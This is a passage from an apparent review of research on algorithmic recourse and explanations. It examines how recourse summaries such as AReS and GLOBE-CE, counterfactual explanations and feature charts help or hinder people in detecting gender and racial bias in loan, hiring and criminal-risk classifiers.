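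If Black Box 1 rejects 20 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the cost per applicant is 0.38 for men and 0.48 for women, so women are again worse off. This happens whenever women's rejection rate is more than about 1.6 times men's. Participants could not have made this calculation because the chart they saw gave no rejection rates.

The choice of measure can matter for trained classifiers too. Barrainkua and colleagues examined a classifier trained with Gupta and colleagues' method to equalise average recourse cost between groups. The two groups' costs were similar among rejected people, but when everyone was counted, the cost was clearly higher for the group that the classifier rejected more often.

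Barrainkua and colleagues also measure social burden, which counts only the cost to people who deserved approval and did not get it. In an experiment on census income data, they adjusted a neural network's decisions to give qualified people of different races the same chance of approval. With one recourse method, this raised the burden on the worst-off group from 6.25 to 11.20. Reducing a prediction bias can therefore make recourse harder, and this conflict is not limited to hand-built examples like Black Box 1.

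Researchers have not yet agreed on one measure of fair recourse. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) lists several competing notions, most of them about cost. Researchers who ask participants whether recourse is "biased" have to choose one notion and make sure participants are using it too.

### Black Box 2 and the effect of costs that are too high

The second classifier was a linear support vector machine trained on the home-equity credit data. Ley and colleagues invented a subgroup of foreign workers and raised its recourse costs. They chose a linear classifier because a formula gives the lowest possible cost for each person, so they could check both methods' results against it.

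A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and approves anyone whose total score is at least zero. If a rejected person's score is $s$, the weights are $w$ and the costs of changing each feature by one unit form the diagonal matrix $C$, the lowest cost is

$$\frac{-s}{\lVert C^{-1} w \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. With two features, weights of 3 and 4 and unit costs of 1, the length is 5, so someone with a score of −10 has a cost of 2 and someone with a score of −20 has a cost of 4. The lowest-cost change has the same direction for both people but is twice as large for the second.

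The GLOBE-CE group saw charts of how coverage rose with cost in each subgroup, the spread of individual costs and the average change. Five of the eight detected the bias and four described it correctly. In the AReS group, one person detected it and nobody described it correctly. Seven of the eight AReS users found the bias hard to describe. They had been less cautious about Black Box 1, for which they saw four tidy rules.

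Ley and colleagues conclude that costs above the true minimum mislead readers. This may well be part of the explanation, since GLOBE-CE's costs were close to the minimum and those from AReS were not. But the displays also differed in format. Participants shown GLOBE-CE could compare the subgroups' costs directly on a chart, while those shown AReS had to work from rules. In a caption, the researchers link the successful answers to showing the distribution of costs. Testing an AReS summary with a chart of its own costs, or GLOBE-CE's directions without a chart, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

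The choice of classifier and data also favoured GLOBE-CE. Its single direction is guaranteed to be able to achieve the lowest cost only when the boundary between approval and rejection is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. The home-equity data has only numerical features, which AReS handles worst. In other experiments, Ley and colleagues switched off the parts of AReS's scoring formula that favour low-cost advice, because AReS was reaching too few people. They do not state whether they did the same for the user study, where it would have mattered a great deal. The first reviewer of the 2020 paper had complained that the hand-built model suited AReS, and a similar complaint could be made about GLOBE-CE here.

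Although the eight GLOBE-CE readers saw nearly exact costs, three of them did not detect a bias that the researchers had deliberately created.

### How a summary can invent or hide a gap

The table gives examples of the errors that Ley and colleagues warn about, which arise when a summary's costs are too high or its coverage is too low. In the last two cases, where the average is 2, half the group need one change and half need three.

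| Effect | True average cost, A and B | Fault in the summary | Average cost shown, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap invented | 2 and 2 | misses the cheapest advice for A | 4 and 2 |
| Gap hidden | 2 and 4 | misses the cheapest advice for A | 4 and 4 |
| Gap invented | 2 and 2 | leaves out the half of B who need three changes | 2 and 1 |
| Gap hidden | 2 and 1 | leaves out the half of A who need three changes | 1 and 1 |

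Low coverage makes a summary misleading because the people left out are often those for whom recourse is hardest. The average cost shown is then too low, so the group looks better off than it is.

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) distinguishes two averages. The conditional mean recourse cost covers only people for whom some of the advice works. The mean recourse cost includes everyone and assigns a fixed, high cost to those whom no advice helps. In the third case above, the conditional means are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A looks worse off. If each of the missing people in B is assigned a cost of 10, B's mean rises to 5.5 and B looks much worse off. The two groups are in fact equal, but their mean recourse costs would match only if the assigned cost were 3.

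Another option is to compare the share of each group that can get approval within a given budget, which avoids choosing a cost for the missing people. But the result can depend on the budget. In the same example, half of each group could get approval with one change, while with three changes the summary would show everyone in A succeeding and still only half of B. Readers would conclude from the three-change shares that B was worse off, but from the conditional averages that A was. Assigning the missing people a high cost is appropriate if the classifier really leaves them no way to get approval, but misleading if the search merely failed to find one. Readers can't tell which is true from the summary alone.

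Coverage in practice is often low enough for this to matter. Ley and colleagues tested a neural network, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on each of four datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage across the three classifiers, including results for Fast AReS, their faster version of the older method.

| Dataset | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
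| Reoffending | 45–79% | 64–83% | 66–83% |
| German credit | 61–85% | 65–85% | 82–95% |
| Credit card default | 7–31% | 93–100% | 96–100% |
| Home-equity credit | 2–5% | 28–92% | 58–100% |

For the neural network on the home-equity data, AReS had an average cost of 1.0, but its advice worked for only 5 percent of rejected people. GLOBE-CE had an average cost of 4.3, and its advice worked for 93 percent. Someone who read only the AReS summary would wrongly think that recourse was easy.

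These figures combine all rejected people, so they do not show whether coverage differed between groups, and such a difference would distort a comparison most. They also depend on who runs the method and how. For a neural network on the reoffending data, Rawal and Lakkaraju got 99 percent, while Ley and colleagues got 51 percent using their own version of AReS, a different network and less than two minutes of searching.

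Coverage tends to fall further when a summary has to be short. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) limited several methods to four recommended changes, about the length of the summaries that participants read in the two user studies. Across five datasets and three types of classifier, Fast AReS covered between 6 and 75 percent of rejected people. On the credit card data, where it had covered at least 93 percent in the earlier tests, it covered no more than 32 percent. GLOBE-CE covered between 28 and 100 percent, but its coverage sometimes varied widely between divisions of the same data. For a neural network on the home-equity data, it averaged 43 percent, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across five divisions.

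Kavouras and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a limit of four fixed changes removes the scaling that GLOBE-CE relies on. But they are right about readability. If everyone in a group moves a different distance, a list of exact advice could have as many entries as the group has members. GLOBE-CE instead shows an average change and a chart of costs, which helps an auditor compare groups but doesn't give any individual specific advice. Kavouras and colleagues also show that using a single direction can require larger changes than necessary. In their example, two people could each gain approval through a small change, but in different directions, so moving both in the same direction raises the total cost. If this happens more in one group than in the other, GLOBE-CE can also show a gap that does not exist.

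These errors are all accidental, but an organisation can also deliberately make explanations understate disparities, so auditors should be wary of summaries they did not produce themselves.

### Whether the costs match people's sense of effort

A summary with full coverage and the lowest possible cost could still mislead if the cost formula reflected effort poorly. In Black Box 1, getting a job, property, savings or healthcare each cost 1, though few people would say that buying a house is exactly as hard as finding a job. Suppose that getting healthcare costs $h$ and everything else still costs 1. The average cost is then $1.8 + 0.1h$ for men and $0.3 + 0.9h$ for women. Women become worse off once $h$ exceeds 1.875, so the "correct" answer about recourse bias holds unless healthcare is nearly twice as hard to get as a job. That margin is fairly wide, but participants had no way to question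 the costs, and someone who thought healthcare very hard to obtain could reasonably have disagreed with the marking.

Ley and colleagues do not claim their costs are realistic. They point out that difficulty varies with a person's circumstances and over time, and that errors in the costs could make comparisons between groups unreliable.

Two larger studies looked at how people respond to recourse advice, though neither asked anyone to detect discrimination. The first, *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024), recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted their own details for an imaginary application, and two weeks later all of them received a rejection and five plans for getting approved. The researchers based each plan on the profile of another person from a pool of 4,057. They measured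 its distance from the participant's own profile both by the number of features that had to change and by the total size of the changes, with each change taken as a fraction of the feature's full range. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection, and whether they would carry it out.

After removing plans that participants said were impossible for them, the researchers had 1,738 evaluations left. Neither measure of distance was related to whether people found a plan a reasonable explanation. Some rejected small changes as too trivial to have mattered. One participant, told to go from a junior college education to a university degree, responded "That's it?", although few people would call this single change a small effort. Others found huge changes convincing because the changes showed them how far they fell short.

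Willingness to act was highest for the smallest distances, fell as the distance grew and then levelled off. Formula costs may therefore match people's reactions to easy advice better than their reactions to hard advice. The one to three changes in Black Box 1 are at the low end of the range that Tominaga and colleagues tested, which went up to 14, so the difference between one change and three probably matters to people, while the difference between eight and eleven might matter very little. However, willingness does not measure effort, since people can be unwilling to do something easy or determined to do something hard. Responses also varied considerably between people, and Tominaga and colleagues did not compare social groups.

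The second study measured what happens when people follow the advice. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked participants to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. (Lakkaraju had also co-created AReS.) Participants had to choose courses that would improve a student's skills enough for a new application to succeed, in as few semesters as possible. They saw either a counterfactual explanation, which gave the nearest set of skill levels that would have been accepted, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The classifier and the explanations did not account for when each course was available.

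In the first experiment, with 100 participants after exclusions, success rates were similar, at 78.5 percent with counterfactuals and 77.2 percent with the ranked lists. When the timetable made the counterfactual's courses slow to complete, students whose counsellors had seen the counterfactual needed 2.90 semesters on average, compared with 2.47 with the list. Most participants followed the counterfactual, although a two-semester route existed. Showing two counterfactuals in a later experiment raised the success rate, but students still needed longer than with the list when the timetable was unfavourable.

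Another comparison in the first experiment is more relevant to recourse bias. Among students given counterfactuals, those with a favourable timetable needed 2.00 semesters, while those with an unfavourable one needed 2.90. Every student in the experiment was at least three steps of skill short of acceptance, so a formula that counts steps would give them all the same recourse cost. The delay came entirely from the timetable, which the researchers had designed to cause it. If the students with the unfavourable timetable had mostly belonged to one social group, perhaps because of jobs or childcare, that group would have waited almost a semester longer, but a recourse summary would have shown no gap between groups.

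Barrainkua and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an algorithm advises every rejected student to retake a standardised test. Students who can afford tutoring and several attempts will find this advice much easier to follow. A summary would need separate costs for each group to show that difference, based on evidence about how hard the change is for its members. Neither the AReS nor the GLOBE-CE user study included such costs.

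## Experiments with counterfactuals for single decisions

Recruiters, judges and refused applicants usually see explanations of single decisions rather than recourse summaries. Three experiments, all much larger than the AReS and GLOBE-CE studies, gave people counterfactuals case by case, but not as recourse advice. In one, some counterfactuals changed the person's race. In the other two, the counterfactual was a comparison for a decision-maker and did not mention the protected attribute. A fourth experiment gave recourse advice to people who imagined that a bank had refused them a loan.

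### Changing the defendant's race

In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues asked 160 crowd workers in the United States to judge a classifier that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on records from Broward County, Florida. Its inputs were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, and previous adult and juvenile convictions. For each of six defendants, participants made their own prediction, saw the classifier's prediction with an explanation, and then rated on a seven-point scale how fairly the software had made its prediction.

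Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

| Style | Content | Varies between defendants? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | plus and minus signs for the weight of each feature | no |
| Demographic | for each age group, race and so on, the share of people in the data with the predicted outcome | only with the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | the changes to single features that would reverse the prediction | yes |
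| Case-based | the number of people in the data with identical features, and the share of them with the predicted outcome | yes |

The sensitivity style is a counterfactual explanation. When a change of race, the protected attribute, would have reversed the prediction, the explanation included that fact. In one example, the explanation was that the classifier would have predicted no further offence by a defendant called Nolan if he had been Caucasian. This explanation gives Nolan no advice.

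Dodge and colleagues describe such cases as having disparate impact, a term that more often refers to unequal outcomes for whole groups. Changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction in only 23 cases and left it unchanged in 992. The classifier used race in every prediction, but with so little weight that race decided the outcome only when the other features left the prediction almost evenly balanced. The coefficient for race was 0.177, which can raise a probability of 50 percent to about 54 percent, so the classifier's confidence in the 23 predictions was never above 54 percent.

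Someone who read the explanations for six defendants chosen at random would therefore probably see no sign of racial bias in this style. The chance of missing all the affected cases is

$$\left(\frac{992}{1015}\right)^6 \approx 0.87$$

The researchers avoided this problem by making sure that race was decisive in two of each participant's six cases. They also gave half of the participants a second classifier, for which they had adjusted the data to reduce racial bias. Its coefficient for race was close to zero.

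Participants rated the original classifier's predictions as less fair than those of the adjusted one. They also gave lower ratings to cases where race was decisive, meaning that changing the defendant's race would change the prediction, than to other cases. This gap was widest with the sensitivity style. It was significantly wider than with the influence style (p = 0.02), but the evidence that it was wider than with the demographic style was weaker (p = 0.07). The influence style could hardly have produced a large gap, because it gave the same information about every defendant. It may be just as good as the sensitivity style at showing that the classifier as a whole is biased, because it shows the weight of race even in the 98 percent of cases where race was not decisive.

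A low fairness rating also doesn't show that a participant detected discrimination. The predictions that depended on race were close to 50/50, and some participants may have objected to them for that reason. One person who saw the case-based style complained that only slightly more than half of the identical defendants had reoffended. Race does seem to have mattered with the sensitivity style, where one participant wrote, "This is racial profiling". The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral basis for predicting crime did not rate the original classifier as less fair than the adjusted one. They may have noticed the role of race and not minded it.

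Dodge and colleagues had expected the sensitivity style to stand out most for the race-dependent cases of the original classifier. Their first test did not support this (p = 0.66). They then tried several combinations of factors, and the result became significant (p = 0.03) only when they added participants' prior views to the analysis. The effect could plausibly depend on people's views, but this analysis is weak evidence that it does.

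*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) studied a more blatant case, in which the explanation for a hiring decision gave the applicant's gender as the reason. Participants judged such decisions more unfair than those with a reason based on experience or with no explanation. According to a footnote, real employers would not give this explanation, because admitting to such a reason is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

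An auditor could still run the test privately. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that flags each decision that changes when the applicant's protected attributes are changed, and explains why. The tool's corrections reduced the disparity between groups but did not remove it, because features that measured merit were also proxies for protected attributes. No study has yet tested whether the tool's explanations affect human reviewers' decisions.

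### Biased recommendations with respectable reasons

An employer's software is more likely to explain a biased recommendation by the candidates' qualifications. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) simulated this with 363 people playing hiring managers, 294 of whom remained after checks for careless or contradictory answers. Each participant chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times unaided, then 20 times with recommendations from what they believed was an AI assistant, then 20 times unaided again. Each candidate had scores for experience, education, references and soft skills, and an AI-generated portrait, which was the only indication of gender. In each phase, 14 of the 20 pairs were a man and a woman. The assistant recommended the man in all 14 for about half of the participants, and the woman in all 14 for the rest.

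About half of each group also saw a counterfactual with every recommendation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been higher. Like recourse advice, this comparison includes something the candidate could improve, but it is shown to the decision-maker and never to the candidate.

For the pairs that mattered, the counterfactual was also false, because the assistant always recommended the favoured gender and a higher education score would not have helped the other candidate. A method that checked its counterfactuals against the assistant's rule would have found that no improvement in qualifications would have changed the recommendation. The experiment therefore tested explanations that covered up a bias, and it bears only indirectly on recourse. However, a classifier that required higher scores of women than of men could produce true counterfactuals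 with the same wording.

Kuhl and Bush relied on two optional questions at the end to find out whether participants had detected the bias. One asked whether participants had noticed anything about the tool, and the other asked what they thought the study was about. Sixty-five percent made a substantive comment on the tool. Seventy-seven people gave a general opinion, such as that it was good or confusing, and 51 guessed at its criteria, such as that it gave extra weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left. Only eight of the 294 participants detected any systematic bias, even though all 14 recommendations favoured the same gender, which would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening if the tool had picked at random.

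Kuhl and Bush do not report how many of the eight had seen counterfactuals, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped people detect the bias or distracted them from it. At most, the explanations helped very little, because 152 of the 294 participants saw counterfactuals, and even if all eight were among them, only 5 percent of that group reported a bias. In the 2020 AReS study, 90 percent did, but those participants had rules sorted by race and answered a direct question about racial bias. Some of the hiring managers may have noticed the pattern without mentioning it.

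People can also overlook a bias when they review a series of cases without counterfactuals. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted every black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Participants reviewed eight candidates, whose profiles included race and gender, and then answered questions about the model's performance and fairness. Nobody worked out the rule, but 12 of the 28 participants who saw the least additional information mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so when the display also included accurate but irrelevant details, such as the model's overall accuracy.

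### Influence without reported awareness

Although few participants in the hiring experiment reported a bias, participants followed the assistant's recommendations about 70 percent of the time when the candidates were comparable. Someone who ignored the assistant would have agreed with it about half the time, so it probably changed around one choice in five. Counterfactuals did not significantly change how often people followed it. Other experiments have found stronger effects. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people hiring recommendations from simulated language models with racial preferences, and participants followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

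The last 20 choices, which participants again made alone, were meant to show whether the assistant had a lasting effect. For each person, Kuhl and Bush calculated

$$\text{bias shift} = \text{preference for men after} - \text{preference for men before}$$

The analysis used only pairs with equal total scores, so that differences in qualifications would not affect the result. This left 130 people who had such pairs both before and after using the assistant. Those who saw no explanations shifted towards the gender their assistant had favoured. Those who saw counterfactuals shifted the other way; for example, people whose assistant had favoured men chose women more often than before. The two patterns differed significantly (p = 0.003).

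Participants' own choices changed, in one direction or the other, although hardly any of them reported that the assistant was biased. People can therefore be influenced by a bias without noticing it. An employer who surveyed these managers would have learned almost nothing about the assistant's bias. Examining their later choices would have revealed a shift, but not which way the assistant leaned. The reversal replaced one preference with another, so it does not mean that counterfactuals made the managers fairer.

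Kuhl and Bush suggest that the counterfactuals gave people an implicit sense of the bias, and that they overcompensated for it. The explanations may instead have worked in a simpler way, by presenting the losing candidate as someone who nearly won. After reading 14 times that a woman would have been chosen with a slightly better record, a manager might think more highly of female candidates without suspecting the assistant. The experiment did not distinguish between these possibilities.

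It is also uncertain whether the reversal is real. The researchers had predicted that people would move towards the assistant's bias, with or without explanations. Pairs with equal scores were uncommon, so many of the 130 participants probably saw only one or two in each phase, which makes each person's preference very hard to measure. The published test covers the overall pattern and does not establish that each group's shift differed from zero.

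### Counterfactuals about risk before trial

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) compared counterfactuals with feature explanations. In the study, 559 crowd workers each estimated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 defendants was to commit another crime before trial. The risk model used age, criminal record and the current charge, but not race or sex. Participants, however, read profiles that included race and sex, because judges have this information.

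One group worked without the model, and another saw its scores with no explanation. Two groups saw the scores along with counterfactuals from DiCE, a program that generates several varied counterfactuals at once. For each defendant, it provided three alternative profiles that would have moved the model's score across the line between high risk and low or medium risk. One of these groups saw profiles in which any of the model's six inputs could change, while the other saw profiles in which only age, previous convictions and the seriousness of the charge could change. The last two groups saw explanations from SHAP, a method that calculates how far each feature moves a score above or below the average. One group saw the full list of features, and the other saw only the strongest in each direction.

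These counterfactuals were comparisons for a decision-maker. They could not mention race because the model did not use it, so any racial bias would have had to enter through proxies such as criminal record.

The researchers took several measurements, some of which concern participants' judgement of the model and others their own predictions:

| Measure | Concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the estimates | own predictions | no explanation improved on the model's score alone |
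| Gap in false positives between black and white defendants | own predictions | no explanation reduced it |
| Confidence matches actual performance | own predictions | in no group |
| More reliance on the model when it is more accurate | own predictions | in every group that saw the model |
| Less reliance on the model when it is less fair | own predictions | in no group |
| Rating of the model's accuracy matches the cases seen | the model | only with the more varied counterfactuals |
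| Rating of the model's fairness matches the cases seen | the model | only with the full SHAP list |

Accuracy was the average of one minus the squared error, so a perfect score was 1. The model's accuracy was 0.80. People who saw the model's scores without explanations averaged 0.76, those with counterfactuals 0.75 or 0.74, and those with SHAP 0.76 or 0.75. The more varied counterfactuals helped people when the model was wrong but did not raise accuracy overall, so they may have made people do worse when the model was right.

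The fairness ratings come closest to measuring detection. Ibrahim and colleagues defined the model's unfairness as the gap between black and white defendants in its false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model had rated as high risk. Participants who were shown counterfactuals did not rate the model as less fair when they had seen a larger gap.

This was a very hard test. Everyone saw the same model, so the gap differed between participants only because they saw different defendants. A typical set of 30 included about 15 black and 10 white defendants, and only those who did not reoffend counted towards the false positive rates, so each rate depended on a few people. Participants were also not told who had gone on to reoffend, which they would have needed to know to recognise a false positive. It would be surprising if any explanation had enabled them to track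 such a gap, and the positive result for SHAP may well be chance. The last five rows of the table summarise 25 tests, five for each group that saw the model. Reliance followed accuracy in all five groups. Of the other 20 tests, two were positive, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

Even so, participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white defendants. The difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale without an explanation, and 0.59 with the more varied counterfactuals. One participant said they had assumed the algorithm would contain some racism, and so had tended to reduce its scores for African-American defendants. They were correcting for a bias they expected rather than one they had detected. Another thought the model had given quite different scores to defendants who differed only in race. This was a false alarm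 about the direct use of race, because the model would have given two such defendants identical scores.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, also found a change in people's decisions that did not depend on detecting real bias, though their study did not use counterfactuals. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions and, in one condition, showed them charts of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants' decisions were less biased in that condition than when they decided alone. But the figures in the charts came from a random number generator and the AI's recommendations were balanced, so there was no real bias to detect.

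Professional judges would probably not do better with counterfactuals than crowd workers. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges could generally read counterfactuals about a pretrial risk score, but mistook them for revisions to the defendant's profile. A judge who makes that mistake would look for errors in the defendant's record and learn little about how the model treats different groups.

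### Recourse advice for a refused applicant

Unlike the counterfactuals above, those in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) were advice for the person affected, although the applications were imaginary. John-Mathews asked 800 members of a consumer panel to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. They all received the details of a woman in the German credit data whom an algorithm had refused but would have accepted as a man. The algorithm used gender in half of the scenarios, and only in those did the list of information it had about the applicant include "Female".

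Two hundred of these people, 100 for each version, received recourse advice. They could have got the loan by agreeing to repay it in less than 12 months, or by asking for between €3,000 and €4,000. The second option meant borrowing more than twice as much, which is odd advice, but the model's behaviour implied it. The advice was the same in both versions, because John-Mathews had restricted it to features that applicants could change.

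People who received this advice responded similarly to the two refusals. Thirty-eight percent criticised the sexist decision and 39 percent the other one, and on average they rated the two equally fair. This is unsurprising, since the only clue was in the list of inputs. More worryingly, 55 percent of people who received no explanation criticised the sexist decision, significantly more than the 38 percent who did so after reading the advice (p = 0.016). People who read the advice were also less willing to contest the decision (37 percent compared with 58), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

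John-Mathews counted every negative comment, whether or not it mentioned sexism, so the count doesn't measure how many people detected discrimination. People may simply complain less when they can do something about a refusal. But discrimination against individuals often comes to light because they complain, so advice that reduces complaints could make discrimination harder to discover even if applicants notice just as much.

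Recourse advice may also leave applicants with a worse idea of how the classifier works. In a companion study, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 people two questions about features that the advice had not mentioned, such as how having life insurance would have affected the decision. Those with no explanation averaged 0.78 correct answers, while those with recourse advice averaged 0.56. Yet the people with advice were more confident that they could predict the algorithm's other decisions. Two questions are weak evidence for a general claim, and the answer to the life insurance question was counterintuitive, since having it lowered the chance of approval. Still, to recognise discrimination, an applicant has to work out how the classifier would have treated somebody else, and the advice appears to have made people worse at that kind of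 inference.

What a reader can learn from a single case thus depends heavily on whether the counterfactual includes the protected attribute. A reader who is told that a different race would have reversed the decision only has to understand this and object to it. If race is absent, any remaining sign of bias may lie in the amount of change required, as with the law students' exam scores, and amounts may be harder to learn from. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) found that 127 people given explanations from a simulated drink-driving app understood those about categories, such as gender, more readily than those about quantities, such as body weight.

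None of these experiments showed participants accurate recourse advice for two similar applicants from different groups side by side. Such a comparison would be the closest single-decision equivalent of the paired rules in the AReS study, and it would give readers a much better chance of seeing that one group has to do more.

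## Experiments with feature explanations and fairness dashboards

Participants in these studies saw information about a model, such as the weight of each feature or figures for whole groups, but no recourse explanations. Researchers recorded what participants noticed or how they decided. Most of these experiments were far larger than the AReS and GLOBE-CE studies.

### Gender in the explanation, or only a university

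A feature explanation shows how much each feature contributed to a decision. If the model uses gender, the explanation can list gender, which recourse advice would leave out. If the model uses a proxy for gender instead, the reader sees only the proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested how much this difference matters in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 369 people in the United States and kept 350 after attention checks. Participants saw ten applicants for small loans, one at a time. For each applicant, they saw a model's prediction of on-time or late repayment and then made their own.

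The loan records came from the lending website Prosper and did not include gender, which US lenders may not consider. The researchers invented a gender for each applicant so that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women had repaid on time. Some participants saw profiles that listed gender, with predictions from a model that used it. Others saw profiles that listed a university instead, with predictions from a model that penalised applicants who had attended women's colleges.

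In both versions, 206 of the 350 participants also saw a bar chart of how strongly each feature pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. The rest saw only the profile and the prediction. They had very little chance of detecting the bias, because the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, a difference of one applicant. In the university version, participants also did not know which applicants were women.

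After deciding on the ten applicants, participants rated the system's fairness across genders on a five-point scale. They could also tick unfairness to a gender as a reason for disagreeing with the system. The table shows how answers and decisions differed between people with and without the chart.

| Effect of the chart | Gender in the profile | University in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
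| Share ticking unfairness to a gender | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | no change |

The chart thus helped people detect direct use of gender but not use of a proxy. Direct use was easy to detect because the question mentioned gender and the chart had a bar labelled "gender". To detect the proxy, a participant had to recognise a college as a women's college and connect that to the size of its bar. Some participants instead came to see the model's prediction as justified. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings.

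Readers of recourse advice are closer to the participants who saw the university, because the advice doesn't mention gender. They may be in an even worse position, because the advice would leave out the university too, since nobody can change where they studied. The penalty for a women's college would then show up only as larger recommended changes to other features.

### Telling people about the bias

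Before participants judged ten more applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model had accepted women at about two-thirds the rate of men. The researchers explained that this broke the 80 percent rule, a standard in US discrimination law under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. In the university version, about half of the participants also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others got a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race.

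The next table gives the changes from the first ten applicants to the second ten in the university version.

| Information added | Measure | Without the bar chart | With the bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | Fairness rating | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.43 |
| Acceptance rates | Share of women accepted | +3 points (not significant) | +7 points |
| Acceptance rates and colleges | Fairness rating | −0.42 | −0.66 |
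| Acceptance rates and colleges | Share of women accepted | +8 points (not significant) | +10 points |

Information about the colleges also made people more likely to tick unfairness to a gender as a reason for disagreeing with the model. The share rose by 22 points among those with the chart and by 3 points, which was not statistically significant, among those who had learned only the acceptance rates. People evidently found it hard to use a general statement about acceptance rates to object to a particular prediction. One participant who had been told only the acceptance rates thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

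The researchers had just told people about the bias, so a lower rating at this stage doesn't show that participants detected it themselves. The ratings fell surprisingly little. When profiles listed gender and participants already had the chart, the average rating didn't change, presumably because it was already low.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that disclosure works best when combined with explanations. The evidence for this is strongest in the fairness ratings. For decisions, the 8-point rise without the chart was about as large as the rises with it, so the study can't show that the chart was necessary, though the rise without it came from only 48 people. No group judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so some of the change may have come from the survey in between, which asked everyone about fairness to different genders.

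### Noticing a bias and going along with it

In the gender version, the bar chart made people more likely to call the model unfair and less likely to accept women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a model's predictions. Several participants commented that they had tried to ignore gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to give her a favourable or neutral prediction. But one participant agreed with a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to repay, and another wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

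There was such a reason in this experiment, because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid on time less often. The chart raised participants' estimated accuracy by four percentage points in the gender version and two in the university version. Someone who noticed the role of gender and only wanted to predict repayment would have done well to follow the model. Participants could therefore have understood the chart perfectly and still accepted fewer women.

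The disclosures mostly undid this effect of the chart. People who had both the chart and a disclosure treated men and women no more equally than people who had neither. In every condition, though, participants' decisions were fairer than the model's.

An explained model may also keep influencing people after they stop using it. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin in which people bid for rental housing with help from a biased model. Explanations led participants to make less fair decisions, even after they lost access to both the predictions and the explanations.

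### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the two versions used different models that could make different predictions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied only the explanation. They gave 600 people the same 14 short biographies, with the same AI recommendations, and asked them to decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

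The researchers trained two models on separate sets of words. One used words relevant to the task, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". They then picked biographies for which both models made the same prediction. A third of the participants saw the first model's most influential words highlighted, a third saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlighting.

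Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six errors matched a stereotype. Three female professors came out as teachers and three male teachers as professors. The models therefore treated these 14 people in exactly the same way. Yet participants who saw gendered words gave the AI an average fairness rating of 2.54 out of 5, while those who saw task-relevant words gave it 3.53. (The researchers didn't ask the group without highlighting.)

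The gap is partly due to the questions participants were asked. The rating averaged their agreement with three statements about the AI's procedures, one of which was that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The procedures did differ, so participants who objected to the use of "husband" had detected a real difference. But those who saw task-relevant words had no comparable clue that the AI's mistakes followed a stereotype. They also didn't know anyone's true occupation, so they couldn't tell that the AI was making mistakes.

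Neither kind of highlighting helped people find the errors. Accuracy was 59.5 percent without highlighting, 56.9 percent with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0 percent with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57.1 percent. People who thought the AI was unfair overrode it more often, both when it was correct and when it was wrong. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overrode 31 percent.

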